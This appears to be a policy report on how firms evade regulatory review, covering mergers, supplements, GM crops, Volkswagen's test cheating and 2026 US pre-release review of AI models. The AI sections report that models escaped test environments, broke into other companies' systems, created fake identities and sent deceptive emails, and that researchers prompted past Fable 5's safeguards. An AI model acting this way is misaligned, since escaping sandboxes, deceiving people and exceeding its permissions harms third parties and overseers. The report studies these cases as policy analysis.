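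Involving the council may also help a new tool succeed. In the 2024 survey, employees were more willing to accept AI in companies that involved their council, though companies with good labour relations might have had more willing employees anyway. Firms also drop AI for reasons unrelated to consultation. In 2025, 40 companies had ended AI projects in IT after a pilot, and in many such cases the tool did not deliver the benefits managers expected.

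### The dispute over a German deadline

In July 2026 the German government announced plans to make it simpler and faster to introduce software and updates while respecting councils' rights. *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung* (Bundesregierung, 2026) sets no deadline for negotiations, but the government asked employers and unions to propose changes by mid-October. The programme goes much further for public authorities. Silent approval after four months would become the norm at federal agencies, unless the agency said that it needed a closer look.

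Employers want time limits for councils too. Bavarian employers called for them in January in vbw's *Flexibilisierung der Personalarbeit* (2026), and dpa-AFX's *Arbeitgeber* (2026) reported in September that employers wanted to restrict and speed up council participation in some cases. In December the national employers' and union federations agreed on a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on codetermination, according to *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026).

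The effect of a deadline would depend on what happened when it expired. If the employer could then switch the system on, the German veto would become much like the French right to give an opinion, and employers would have little reason to compromise as the deadline approached. If the dispute instead went automatically to the conciliation board, employers would know when negotiations would end, and employees would keep their right to a binding decision. The board would need enough capacity to rule quickly, which the EPA has lacked in reviewing new chemicals.

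## How do firms and users avoid review?

The French company that began testing AI tools without consulting its works council had to suspend them 13 months after it first presented the plan. Other employers have probably done the same, and nobody sued them. Whether skipping a review is worth the risk depends on a simple comparison. Evasion pays when

cost of waiting > chance of being caught × penalty

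A firm has a financial reason to avoid review when the review would cost more than the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. Suppose a ten-month review would cost a firm $2 million, counting lost sales, tests, fees and the risk of rejection. If the chance of being caught is 5%, only a penalty above $40 million will deter the firm. A regulator can lower that figure to $20 million by halving the cost of the review or doubling the chance of detection.

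The penalty that matters is the one officials would actually impose. If thousands of people break a rule at once, the authorities may be unable or unwilling to punish them all. Comparing the gain from evasion with the likely penalty also leaves out habit, conscience and reputation, which keep many firms honest even when cheating would be profitable. The comparison shows where the pressure to evade is greatest, but not how many firms will evade review.

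Firms face no penalty for avoiding review legally, so they will use an exempt route whenever that costs less than waiting. For example, some companies avoided the FDA's queue by launching drugs abroad first.

### Staying under a threshold

The best measurement of this kind of evasion comes from company mergers rather than technology. Mergers are useful here because Congress suddenly changed the trigger for review for some deals but not others, without changing which mergers were illegal.

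Before 1976, American companies could merge with a rival quietly and then drag out the court case. In *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, Stapp (2019) describes a gas company that bought its only potential competitor. The government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore made companies notify the antitrust agencies of larger mergers and wait 10 to 30 days before completing them. In 2001, Congress raised the notification threshold from $10–15 million to $50 million, and notifications fell by 70%.

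Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared mergers that the change had newly exempted with larger ones that still had to notify, and mergers between competitors with other mergers. The rise was concentrated in newly exempt mergers between competitors. A booming economy would also have increased large deals, and savings on paperwork would have encouraged small deals of every kind, so neither alone would explain this pattern. Investigations of newly exempt deals fell almost to zero.

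The change led to about 324 extra mergers between competitors each year, according to Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”*. The average acquired company had revenue of $15.4 million, so the extra mergers covered about $50 billion of sales over ten years. (The appendix gives $53 billion, but its inputs multiply to $50 billion.) Most of the extra mergers were deals that companies would not have attempted if an agency had been likely to look at them.

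Stapp accepts that the threshold changed behaviour but argues that the data can't show harm. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, and these codes are very broad. A firm may also avoid review because it fears the agency will block a harmless deal by mistake. Wollmann agrees that the 2019 results do not establish which threshold is best.

*How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study by Wollmann that measured harm directly, examined about 4,000 changes of ownership at American kidney dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only about half of them. Patients need treatment several times a week and go to a clinic nearby, so a company can create a local monopoly by buying the only other clinic in town for $3 million to $5 million. When companies reported a purchase that would have left a highly concentrated market, the Federal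 Trade Commission (FTC) made them sell clinics in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for purchases that were exempt from reporting.

Medicare sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality. After purchases that were exempt from notice and greatly increased concentration, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share hospitalized rose by 4 points from 64%. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every purchase would have brought benefits of $2.1 billion and cost the agencies $10 million. The benefit estimate comes from a model of how clinics and patients behave, and the cost estimate leaves out what companies would have spent on filing. Even if filing had cost ten times as much as the agencies' work, the benefits would have been far larger than the total cost.

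Companies can also change the size of a deal to fit under the threshold. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40% more deals than expected just below it. This is hard to test because buyers like round numbers, which could also produce a cluster. In Wollmann's data, 293 deals were worth exactly $50 million, while the neighbouring $100,000 bands held 5 to 10 each. But the threshold has risen with the economy since 2005, and the cluster has moved with it each year. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary by the same researchers, no such cluster appeared for hotels and property companies, which never have to notify.

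The contracts suggest that buyers avoided giving notice by paying less up front and making up for it with benefits that did not count as clearly towards the price, such as a job for the seller's chief executive or longer insurance cover for its directors. They also used more earnouts, payments that depend on how the business performs later, which leave room to argue about what a deal is worth. The Act forbids companies to adjust a deal's value to avoid notice, so some of this was probably illegal.

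Other companies kept the price of their mergers secret. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that about 60% of American mergers between 1994 and 2011 had no published value. Researchers had usually assumed that these deals were too small to matter. After 2001, mergers with undisclosed terms rose by nearly 50% relative to other mergers, and the increase was again concentrated in mergers between competitors. Agencies can challenge exempt mergers, so lawyers advise clients that announcing one could attract an agency's attention.

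Asking companies that do notify for more information would not solve this, because deals below the reporting threshold ($133.9 million in 2026) are exempt whatever the form requires. The FTC expanded its form in 2024, and a federal court struck down the new version in February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review*). The ruling affects only what a filing contains (Katten, *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay*).

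### Choosing an exempt category

A company can also avoid review by putting its product in a category that doesn't require it. Device makers do this in part when they stay close to old designs to qualify for a lighter review. Dietary supplements in the US, such as vitamins and herbal pills, are a more extreme case. Under a 1994 law, companies can sell supplements without approval if they do not claim to treat a disease. They have to notify the FDA only if a supplement contains a new ingredient. The notice is due at least 75 days before sale and must include evidence that the supplement is reasonably safe.

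Nutritional Outlook, a trade magazine, quotes the FDA's estimate that the dietary supplement market grew from about 4,000 products in 1994 to between 50,000 and 80,000 or more. In that time the agency received only about 1,200 notifications of new ingredients. The FDA wrote that companies should have submitted more than 4,600 others. AgencyIQ's *FDA declines hearing request about New Dietary Ingredients enforcement guidance* puts the missing number at about 3,400, which suggests that 4,600 was the total due. By these figures, companies submitted between a fifth and a quarter of the notifications the law required, though both figures rest on the FDA's guess about products it never saw.

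Companies can lawfully sell a product as a supplement, but not without filing any required notification. Many skipped it anyway, because a notification gives the FDA a chance to object and may expose a company's safety data and manufacturing methods to competitors. In WholeFoods Magazine's *CRN Reacts to FDA's NDI Enforcement Discretion Draft Guidance*, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade association, complained that the agency provided no "meaningful consequences for the failure to file" and said that companies often could not tell when an ingredient counted as new. A trade association has reason to blame the regulator, but here it was faulting the FDA for leniency towards companies that broke the rule.

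In response, FDA (2022) proposed an amnesty that would let companies submit late notifications for a limited time without being punished for the delay, though it would not cover unsafe products. Federal Register's *Policy Regarding Certain New Dietary Ingredients and Dietary Supplements* (2022) shows that the FDA expected 3,500 companies to come forward over six months. A company that expects never to be caught gains nothing by filing, so the offer would work best if the FDA also began to punish companies that ignored it.

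Regulators can be slow to act when they bear the burden of proof, as with the weight-loss ingredient ephedra. The FDA proposed restrictions in 1997 and collected thousands of reports of harm, but it did not ban ephedrine alkaloids in supplements until 2004. It was the first time the agency had removed a supplement ingredient as an unreasonable risk.

Laboratory tests escaped review because the FDA chose not to enforce its own rules. A company that sells a test kit to hospitals generally needs the FDA's clearance or approval, but since 1976 the FDA has mostly not required this of tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. JD Supra explains that in 1976 laboratories made these tests mainly in small batches for local patients. A laboratory can now receive samples by post from the whole country, so a company can serve a national market without selling a kit.

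Nobody knows how many laboratory developed tests exist. When the FDA proposed to end their exemption from review, outside estimates ranged from 13 to 310 tests per laboratory, according to its *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, the economic analysis behind its decision. The agency estimated 67. It put the annual benefits of reviewing the tests at $3.5 billion, mainly from fewer wrong diagnoses, and the annual costs at $1.3 billion. But benefits could be as low as $1 billion and costs as high as $3.6 billion, and the agency was assessing its own rule.

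The rule never took full effect. A court vacated it in March 2025 after laboratory groups sued, and MedTech Dive reports that the FDA declined to appeal and restored the old wording. Laboratories had a strong reason to defend the exemption because they had built their businesses around it for almost fifty years. Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests* warns companies that the exemption still does not cover a test designed in one laboratory and used in another.

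### Planting before approval

In the cases so far, sellers avoided review by fitting their products or deals into an exemption. In India and Brazil, farmers planted genetically modified crops before regulators approved them.

Monsanto's Indian partner, Mahyco, received permission in 1995 to import cotton seed with the Bt gene, which makes the plant poisonous to bollworms. It began large field trials in 1998 and was still waiting for approval in 2001, when bollworms devastated the cotton crop in the state of Gujarat. According to Mother Jones' *Biotech's Black Market*, fields planted with a seed called Navbharat 151 were untouched. Mahyco tested the plants and found the Bt gene.

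The regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, learned of the crop only that September. Press Information Bureau (2001), the Indian government's news service, said that Navbharat Seeds had marketed the seed as an ordinary hybrid. A preliminary inquiry found the crop on nearly 10,000 hectares, according to *Indian biosafety under test* (2001), a report archived by GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops. The government threatened to burn the fields and filed criminal charges against Navbharat. In an interview in India Environment Portal's *Unfair ban*, the company said it had used conventional breeding and had not known the gene was there. Its owner had once worked for Mahyco, BioSpectrum reports.

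Many of the farmers did not weigh the wait for approval against the penalty for planting without it. Bunsha's *A can of boll worms* describes one who bought the seed on a shopkeeper's advice and learned what it was from television. The threat to burn his crop was hard to carry out because he had not knowingly done anything wrong. The seller fits this trade-off better, because farmers had no legal alternative while approval was pending, and Indian law did not then protect seeds as intellectual property, so Monsanto could not sue for patent infringement.

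The committee approved three of Mahyco's varieties in March 2002 (GMWatch, *Gujarat's chief minister "Bt" crazy*, 2004), about six months after it discovered the illegal crop. The discovery may have sped up the decision, since farmers had seen the seed work and refusing approval would have been unpopular. But the official trials had been running for more than three years, so approval could have come at about the same time anyway.

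The illegal trade continued after approval, so the wait for approval was not the only reason for it. In June 2003 the committee was still expressing concern about illegal production in Gujarat, according to Press Information Bureau's *GEAC Gives Its Approval for Largescale Trial of RCH 2 Bt Cotton*. Farmers could now buy legal seed, but at 1,600 rupees a packet it cost more than any of the roughly ten unapproved brands that BioSpectrum lists.

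India's government paid for gene-testing kits, set labelling standards and named an official laboratory to check suspect seed, according to an answer in Parliament. These measures made illegal seed easier to identify but did not end the trade. Twenty years after the first approval, farmers' groups quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *With India dragging its feet on approving new insect resistant Bt GMO* (2022) said their members would keep using newer unapproved seeds because these controlled weeds and cut costs. One of the farmers' leaders called for faster approval. That would help farmers who want a new trait more than those who want a lower price.

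Brazil's biosafety commission cleared a soybean that tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate in 1998, but a court blocked planting because nobody had done an environmental impact study. Farmers in the southern state of Rio Grande do Sul smuggled in seed from neighboring Argentina, where it was already legal. By common estimates, most of the state's soy crop was genetically modified by 2003. The government faced a harvest that nobody could lawfully sell, and it gave way and allowed the sale.

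Brazil's government issued an emergency decree that allowed the sale of the illegally planted soy, then used further decrees to permit the next two plantings. Congress passed a permanent law in 2005. Enforcement had become harder as evasion spread, because officials could not destroy a whole state's crop as they could a single farmer's. Farmers who expected this had little reason to fear the legal penalty. Brazil also lost the information that the court had demanded, because the soy was growing across the state before anyone had studied its effects there.

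### AI tools that employees bring to work

Review is easier to avoid with AI chatbots than with modified crops, which have to be brought into the country and planted. An employee can start using a chatbot in a browser within a minute, often for free, and the employer may never find out. In *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is in Germany by surveying nearly 10,000 employees between July and December 2024 and weighting the answers to represent the workforce.

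The survey found that 64% of employees used AI tools at work at least occasionally, and about 20% used them often or always. Only about a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main tool, so about 43% of all employees mainly used a tool their employer had not introduced. Surveys of German firms put adoption at only 10% to 27%, partly because managers don't count tools employees found for themselves.

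The study's "informal" users include employees whose managers encouraged them, employees whose managers didn't care, and employees who broke a company rule. The 43% is therefore an upper limit on evasion, and probably far above the true figure. ZEW's *Employees Use AI*, a summary from one of the institutes behind the survey, attributes the gap to firms adopting AI more slowly than their staff would like.

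The study did not test whether works councils or company rules push employees towards informal tools, though two of its figures provide weak evidence. Its models include education, age, personality, workplace size and industry, and education was the clearest predictor of AI use.

If works councils caused much informal AI use, it should be especially common in large workplaces, which usually have a council. Workplaces with more than 250 employees accounted for 32% of informal users, 36% of formal users and 31% of employees who did not use AI. Those shares are too similar to suggest a large effect, although large firms' bigger IT budgets could hide one.

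The public sector employed 35% of non-users and 32% of informal users, but only 21% of formal users. Public employers were thus much less likely to provide a tool, while their staff used their own tools nearly as often as other workers did. Arntz and colleagues mention regulatory requirements, poor preparation and institutional constraints as possible reasons. Consultation with staff councils could be part of the reason, but the survey cannot separate these causes.

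The law can also make informal use easier than official adoption. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court allowed an employer to let staff use ChatGPT through private accounts without the works council's agreement. The employer could not see what employees did in those accounts, so the rule requiring agreement on monitoring technology did not apply. If the company had bought the tool and run it on its own systems, it would probably have had to negotiate with the council.

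Private accounts prevent employer surveillance but may increase other risks, because the company can't control what customer data employees paste into them. Informal users reported smaller gains in speed and quality from AI, and about 23% used it often or always, compared with 45% of formal users. Formal users were about 8 percentage points more likely to have attended training, but also faced more supervision by AI systems. Some of these differences may exist because employers introduce tools in jobs where AI is most useful.

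### Passing the test without meeting its purpose

A company can also go through the whole review and cheat on it, as Volkswagen did with diesel cars. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the sequence from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the length of the drive, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road the software weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

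About 11 million cars worldwide carried the software, including roughly half a million in the United States. American regulators certified the cars year after year, starting with the 2009 models. Longer laboratory testing would not have helped, because regulators would still have been measuring the car in the state its makers had prepared for the test.

The first evidence of Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests came from outside the approval process. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions equipment. The engineers reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times, while a BMW tested the same way generally met it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator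 found that emissions were still too high. The company admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators had made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesel models until it explained the results.

A heavy penalty does little to deter cheating if managers think nobody will check. After cheating on diesel emissions tests, Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and its total costs worldwide have passed $30 billion. If cheating saved, hypothetically, $300 a car in parts and engineering, the savings across 11 million cars would be $3.3 billion, and the scheme would have been profitable on average as long as the chance of being caught was below about 11%. Managers could easily have believed the chance was that low, because the company had passed the same test for years.

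Within days of the scandal, the US EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under unannounced conditions. From 2017 the European Union required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment, although at first it let them emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit. A fixed, published test gives makers the same opportunity to cheat whenever they control how the product responds to it, which is also a concern with AI models.

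### What reduced evasion and what did not

| Case | What reduced evasion | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Small mergers | A duty to notify before closing | A ban on adjusting a deal's value, and longer forms for those who file |
| Dietary supplements | Nothing with a measured effect | A duty to notify that the FDA seldom enforced |
| Laboratory tests | Nothing so far | A rule that came after almost fifty years of exemption |
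| Modified crops | Legal seed, for farmers who had only lacked access to it | Threats to burn crops, and test kits |
| AI at work | Unknown | Unknown |
| Diesel cars | Road tests, and the power to refuse the next certificate | More of the same laboratory test |

The measures that worked gave regulators information that the evader did not control. Merging companies had to notify regulators before closing, and the engineers in West Virginia tested cars outside the conditions that Volkswagen had prepared for. Regulators could also still withhold permission to complete the deal or a certificate for next year's models. Indian officials had good information from the autumn of 2001, but farmers had already planted the seed, and destroying it would have hurt them most.

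None of these cases tests the effect of raising the penalty alone. In the supplement and crop cases, officials seldom imposed the existing penalties, so a larger statutory fine would probably have changed little. Volkswagen's punishment may have frightened other carmakers, but regulators changed the tests at about the same time, so the two effects can't be separated.

Making review less burdensome is the other way to reduce the incentive to evade it, and how well this works depends on why people were evading. Approval in India gave farmers legal seed but left the cheap copies on sale. For small mergers, Wollmann supports a simpler form that would take companies little effort and still notify the agency in time. Washington State has adopted a broad notification duty, California and Colorado have followed, and Australia made notification compulsory in 2026. Companies' responses to these laws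 will show whether they still restructure deals to avoid an early notice that takes little effort.

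## What has pre-release review of AI models done so far?

Until the summer of 2026, the US government had no formal process for examining AI models before release. Leading developers already let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, test their models under private agreements. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Less than two months later, President Trump signed an order creating a review process.

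### Up to 30 days' access

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, review has three steps.

1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities.
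2. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and power grids.

The trigger for review is unusual because it is secret. A drug company knows that every new drug needs approval, but an AI developer can't be sure that a model is covered until it asks. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so other dangers, such as a model's knowledge of biology, would not trigger review.

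The order needs no rule for what happens if the 30 days end without a decision, because officials don't have to make one. The company may go ahead once the period ends. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, written by WilmerHale lawyers on the day of the signing, concluded that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. The order also expressly bars its use to create a mandatory licence.

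The 30-day window comes before release to partners, so a company that used all of it and then gave its partners two weeks would reach the public after about six weeks.

### From 90 days to 30

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes an earlier draft that allowed up to 90 days of access. KRDO, an American broadcaster, reported that some of the companies preferred a shorter period, such as 14 days.

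Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May, but called off the ceremony while technology executives were on their way to it. He said the order might get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). He signed the 30-day version twelve days later. The lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), found only one other notable change to the review process, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted.

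The companies broadly supported testing and mostly argued about the length of the review window, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). They also did not know whether they could share a model under American review with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

A 90-day review would be short for a drug, but it can be longer than the time between AI model releases. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and gave its successor, GPT-6 Astra, to the first customers 56 days later, on 3 September. A 90-day review of Astra would have had to start before GPT-5.6 was on general sale. Rolling review could help, but in August officials asked companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible, which leaves less room for review to overlap with development.

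### What happened to each release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few cybersecurity partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners |
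| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 1 August | Officials finish the detailed framework that the order called for |
| 4 August | The White House goes through it with selected companies but does not publish it |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to selected customers after a government review |
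| 30 November | Anthropic announces that it is holding back its newest model for six weeks |

The restrictions on Anthropic's models came after release and under a different power, export control. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's directive covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as people abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days.

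The delay to GPT-5.6 is easier to interpret, because OpenAI had planned an open launch for 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners and told officials who they were. McNeal (2026) reports in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would approve access "customer by customer". The public got the model 13 days later, after what Quartz (2026) describes as approval by the administration.

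| Model | Date given to the government | First release | General release | Delay that can be dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Not public | 9 June | 9 June, and again on 1 July | 19 days offline |
| GPT-5.6 | Before 26 June | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days after the planned launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Before 3 September | 3 September | Promised "in the coming days" | None |

Outsiders cannot calculate the full time from submission to general release for any of the three models because the submission dates are not public. It was more than 13 days for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI had shown officials the model's capabilities before the limited launch.

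It is impossible to tell how much of Astra's delay came from the government and how much from OpenAI. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then held Astra back for an unspecified time to add safeguards. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) adds that OpenAI had already slowed the release for more testing after judging that the model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its own safety policy. A limited launch also gave the company time to find enough computing power for a very large model.

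### What the reviews found and fixed

The only finding described in detail concerns Fable 5. Amazon researchers found a way to get around the model's safeguards through prompting. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed the export controls after learning of the researchers' report.

Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models and reported the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that matched Fable 5. If these results are right, the controls took a product away from all its users, while attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere.

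Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but the comparison names the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat it.

In response, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and it stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, judged both sets extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish how much more often.

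By Anthropic's own description, the bypass reached only tasks that were probably harmless, which its classifiers block as a safety margin. On that account the 19 days were mostly a wrongful delay. Officials could not be sure of this on 12 June, though, and no agreed scale existed for judging how serious such a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a bypass on four things:

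- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily others could find it

The Amazon technique would score low on the first.

Much less is public about GPT-5.6. CAISI evaluated it, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns for the company to resolve, but neither side has listed the concerns or the fixes. OpenAI did most of the known testing itself. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip to run automated searches for ways around the safeguards.

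No one has published what the government learned from its review of Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the review the company's "standard testing process" and declined to explain it. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, but *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra's protections as OpenAI's own response to the model's capabilities.

### Measured delays and unmeasured effects

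The delays of 13 and 19 days are measured, but the larger claims about the harm from review are not. OpenAI argued that restricted releases keep the best tools from businesses, partners abroad and the people who defend computer systems. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a forecast by a geopolitical analysis firm, warned that the limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. Stratfor published it on 30 June, the day the controls on Fable 5 ended and nine days before the public got GPT-5.6. If such delays stay at two or three weeks, the damage should be smaller than a forecast made during them would imply. However, a company that expects an unpredictable ban may also invest less, which would not show up in release dates.

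The benefits are just as uncertain. No one has identified an attack that the reviews prevented, but they may have prevented some without anyone knowing.

Testing can itself do harm. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026), the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safeguards. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours and is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

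In a similar accident, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's service during a test because a contractor had misconfigured the test environment. Reviewing a drug application doesn't carry this risk, because a drug can't act on anyone outside the trial. For AI models, the risk increases with the model's capabilities and the number of organisations testing it.

### Can a company refuse?

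The order calls the framework voluntary, but think tanks on the right and left argue that it is not voluntary in practice. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as a de facto licensing system on the day GPT-5.6 went to its first partners. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same argument at greater length. It argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, and that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

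The timing is consistent with punishment but doesn't prove it. The detailed framework did not exist in June, so Anthropic could not have been punished for staying out of it. The company had also been working with officials on the new approach for about ten weeks, and the controls followed a report about a specific flaw. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It is worried because this administration has a record of punishing opponents and had been fighting Anthropic in court since February over a separate dispute with the Defense Department.

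Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not impose mandatory preclearance without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. But the government already has the power to control exports. That power covers only foreign access, yet it worked as a complete ban on Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A company able to verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

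Companies deciding whether to evade review in other industries weigh the likely penalty against the burden of complying, and the same comparison explains why AI developers cooperate. A developer can't launch a leading model in secret, so it would almost certainly be caught, and the government needed only three days to impose the penalty on Anthropic. A two-week wait is a small burden by comparison. A company would need a very strong reason to refuse, and none of the releases so far shows what would happen if a company did refuse.

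OpenAI called the limited release of GPT-5.6 a short-term step and objected to making it the normal procedure. Anthropic asked for strong, transparent rules that apply equally to every frontier developer. Altman confirmed in July that talks with the administration about a possible government equity stake were continuing. A government that owned part of an AI company would have a financial reason to review that company's models leniently and to delay reviews of its rivals' models.

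### The unpublished framework

Agencies had 60 days to work out the framework's details, and they finished on 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the White House showed the framework to a selected group of companies. The administration decided not to publish it, and it was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know at that point, including which models are covered and whether a developer may share them with foreign governments. Companies had already asked about sharing with foreign governments in May.

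What the public knows comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports these main points:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the model's files to itself. It must also be state of the art and pose a national security risk, but the framework defines neither of these.
- Open models, whose files anyone can download, are exempt.
- During the 30 days, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs everyone who uses it and limits access by the developer's own employees.
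- Officials from several agencies carry out the review together.

The limit on employees matters because companies use new models internally before they sell them. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model, so a review only at public launch would have come too late.

The exemption for open models covers the ones that worry Washington most, which come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It also lets American developers avoid the 30-day delay by publishing their models' files, much as sellers of dietary supplements and laboratory tests in the United States could avoid review by choosing an exempt category. Few developers are likely to do so for that reason alone, since giving a model away would cost them far more than a month's delay.

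In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) summarises their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers, while smaller and open-source companies, mostly absent from the briefings, do not know what the framework requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the two groups that led the letter, had objected on safety grounds in August: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

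Pre-release review could strengthen or weaken competition. Large developers helped to write the rules, know what evidence officials want and can send staff to Washington. These advantages may matter, since Stern found that unclear requirements slowed the review of new medical devices. But many smaller companies have models that are too weak to be covered, so they face no wait. Makers of open models told Nolan that even an exemption could hurt them if customers came to prefer "government-approved" products. Nobody has yet produced data on market shares or lost customers to support any of these claims.

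A secret rulebook also prevents the kind of research that exists for drugs. Economists could study FDA deadlines because the agency publishes its goals and approval dates. They can't do the same for AI until the government publishes at least the start and end dates of each review.

### Anthropic's own delay

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would hold back its newest model for six weeks. He wrote that without better safeguards the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company had found its misuse classifiers did not yet meet the standard it thinks more capable models need. The company will extend the delay if it has not made enough progress by January.

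| | Government review | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Up to 30 days | 42 days, possibly more |
| Ends when | The time runs out | The company is satisfied |
| Use by the company's own staff | Limited during the review, according to reports | Limited until testing and monitoring improve |
| Who can shorten it | The developer | The developer |

Anthropic's six-week delay was more than three times as long as the public's 13-day wait for GPT-5.6. It is the longest delay to a frontier model in 2026 for which dates are known, and Anthropic chose it voluntarily. This weakens the claim that even a month of review is commercially impossible, though Anthropic may have been unusually willing to wait, and Amodei called the delays costly without giving a figure.

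A company that finds flaws in its own model knows how to use the extra time. Anthropic can spend the six weeks on a classifier, whereas officials with 30 days must first learn how the model behaves. But when the company ends the delay, outsiders can't check whether the safeguards are good enough, except through evaluators the company has let in. Anthropic has given access similar to its employees' to some outside organisations, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

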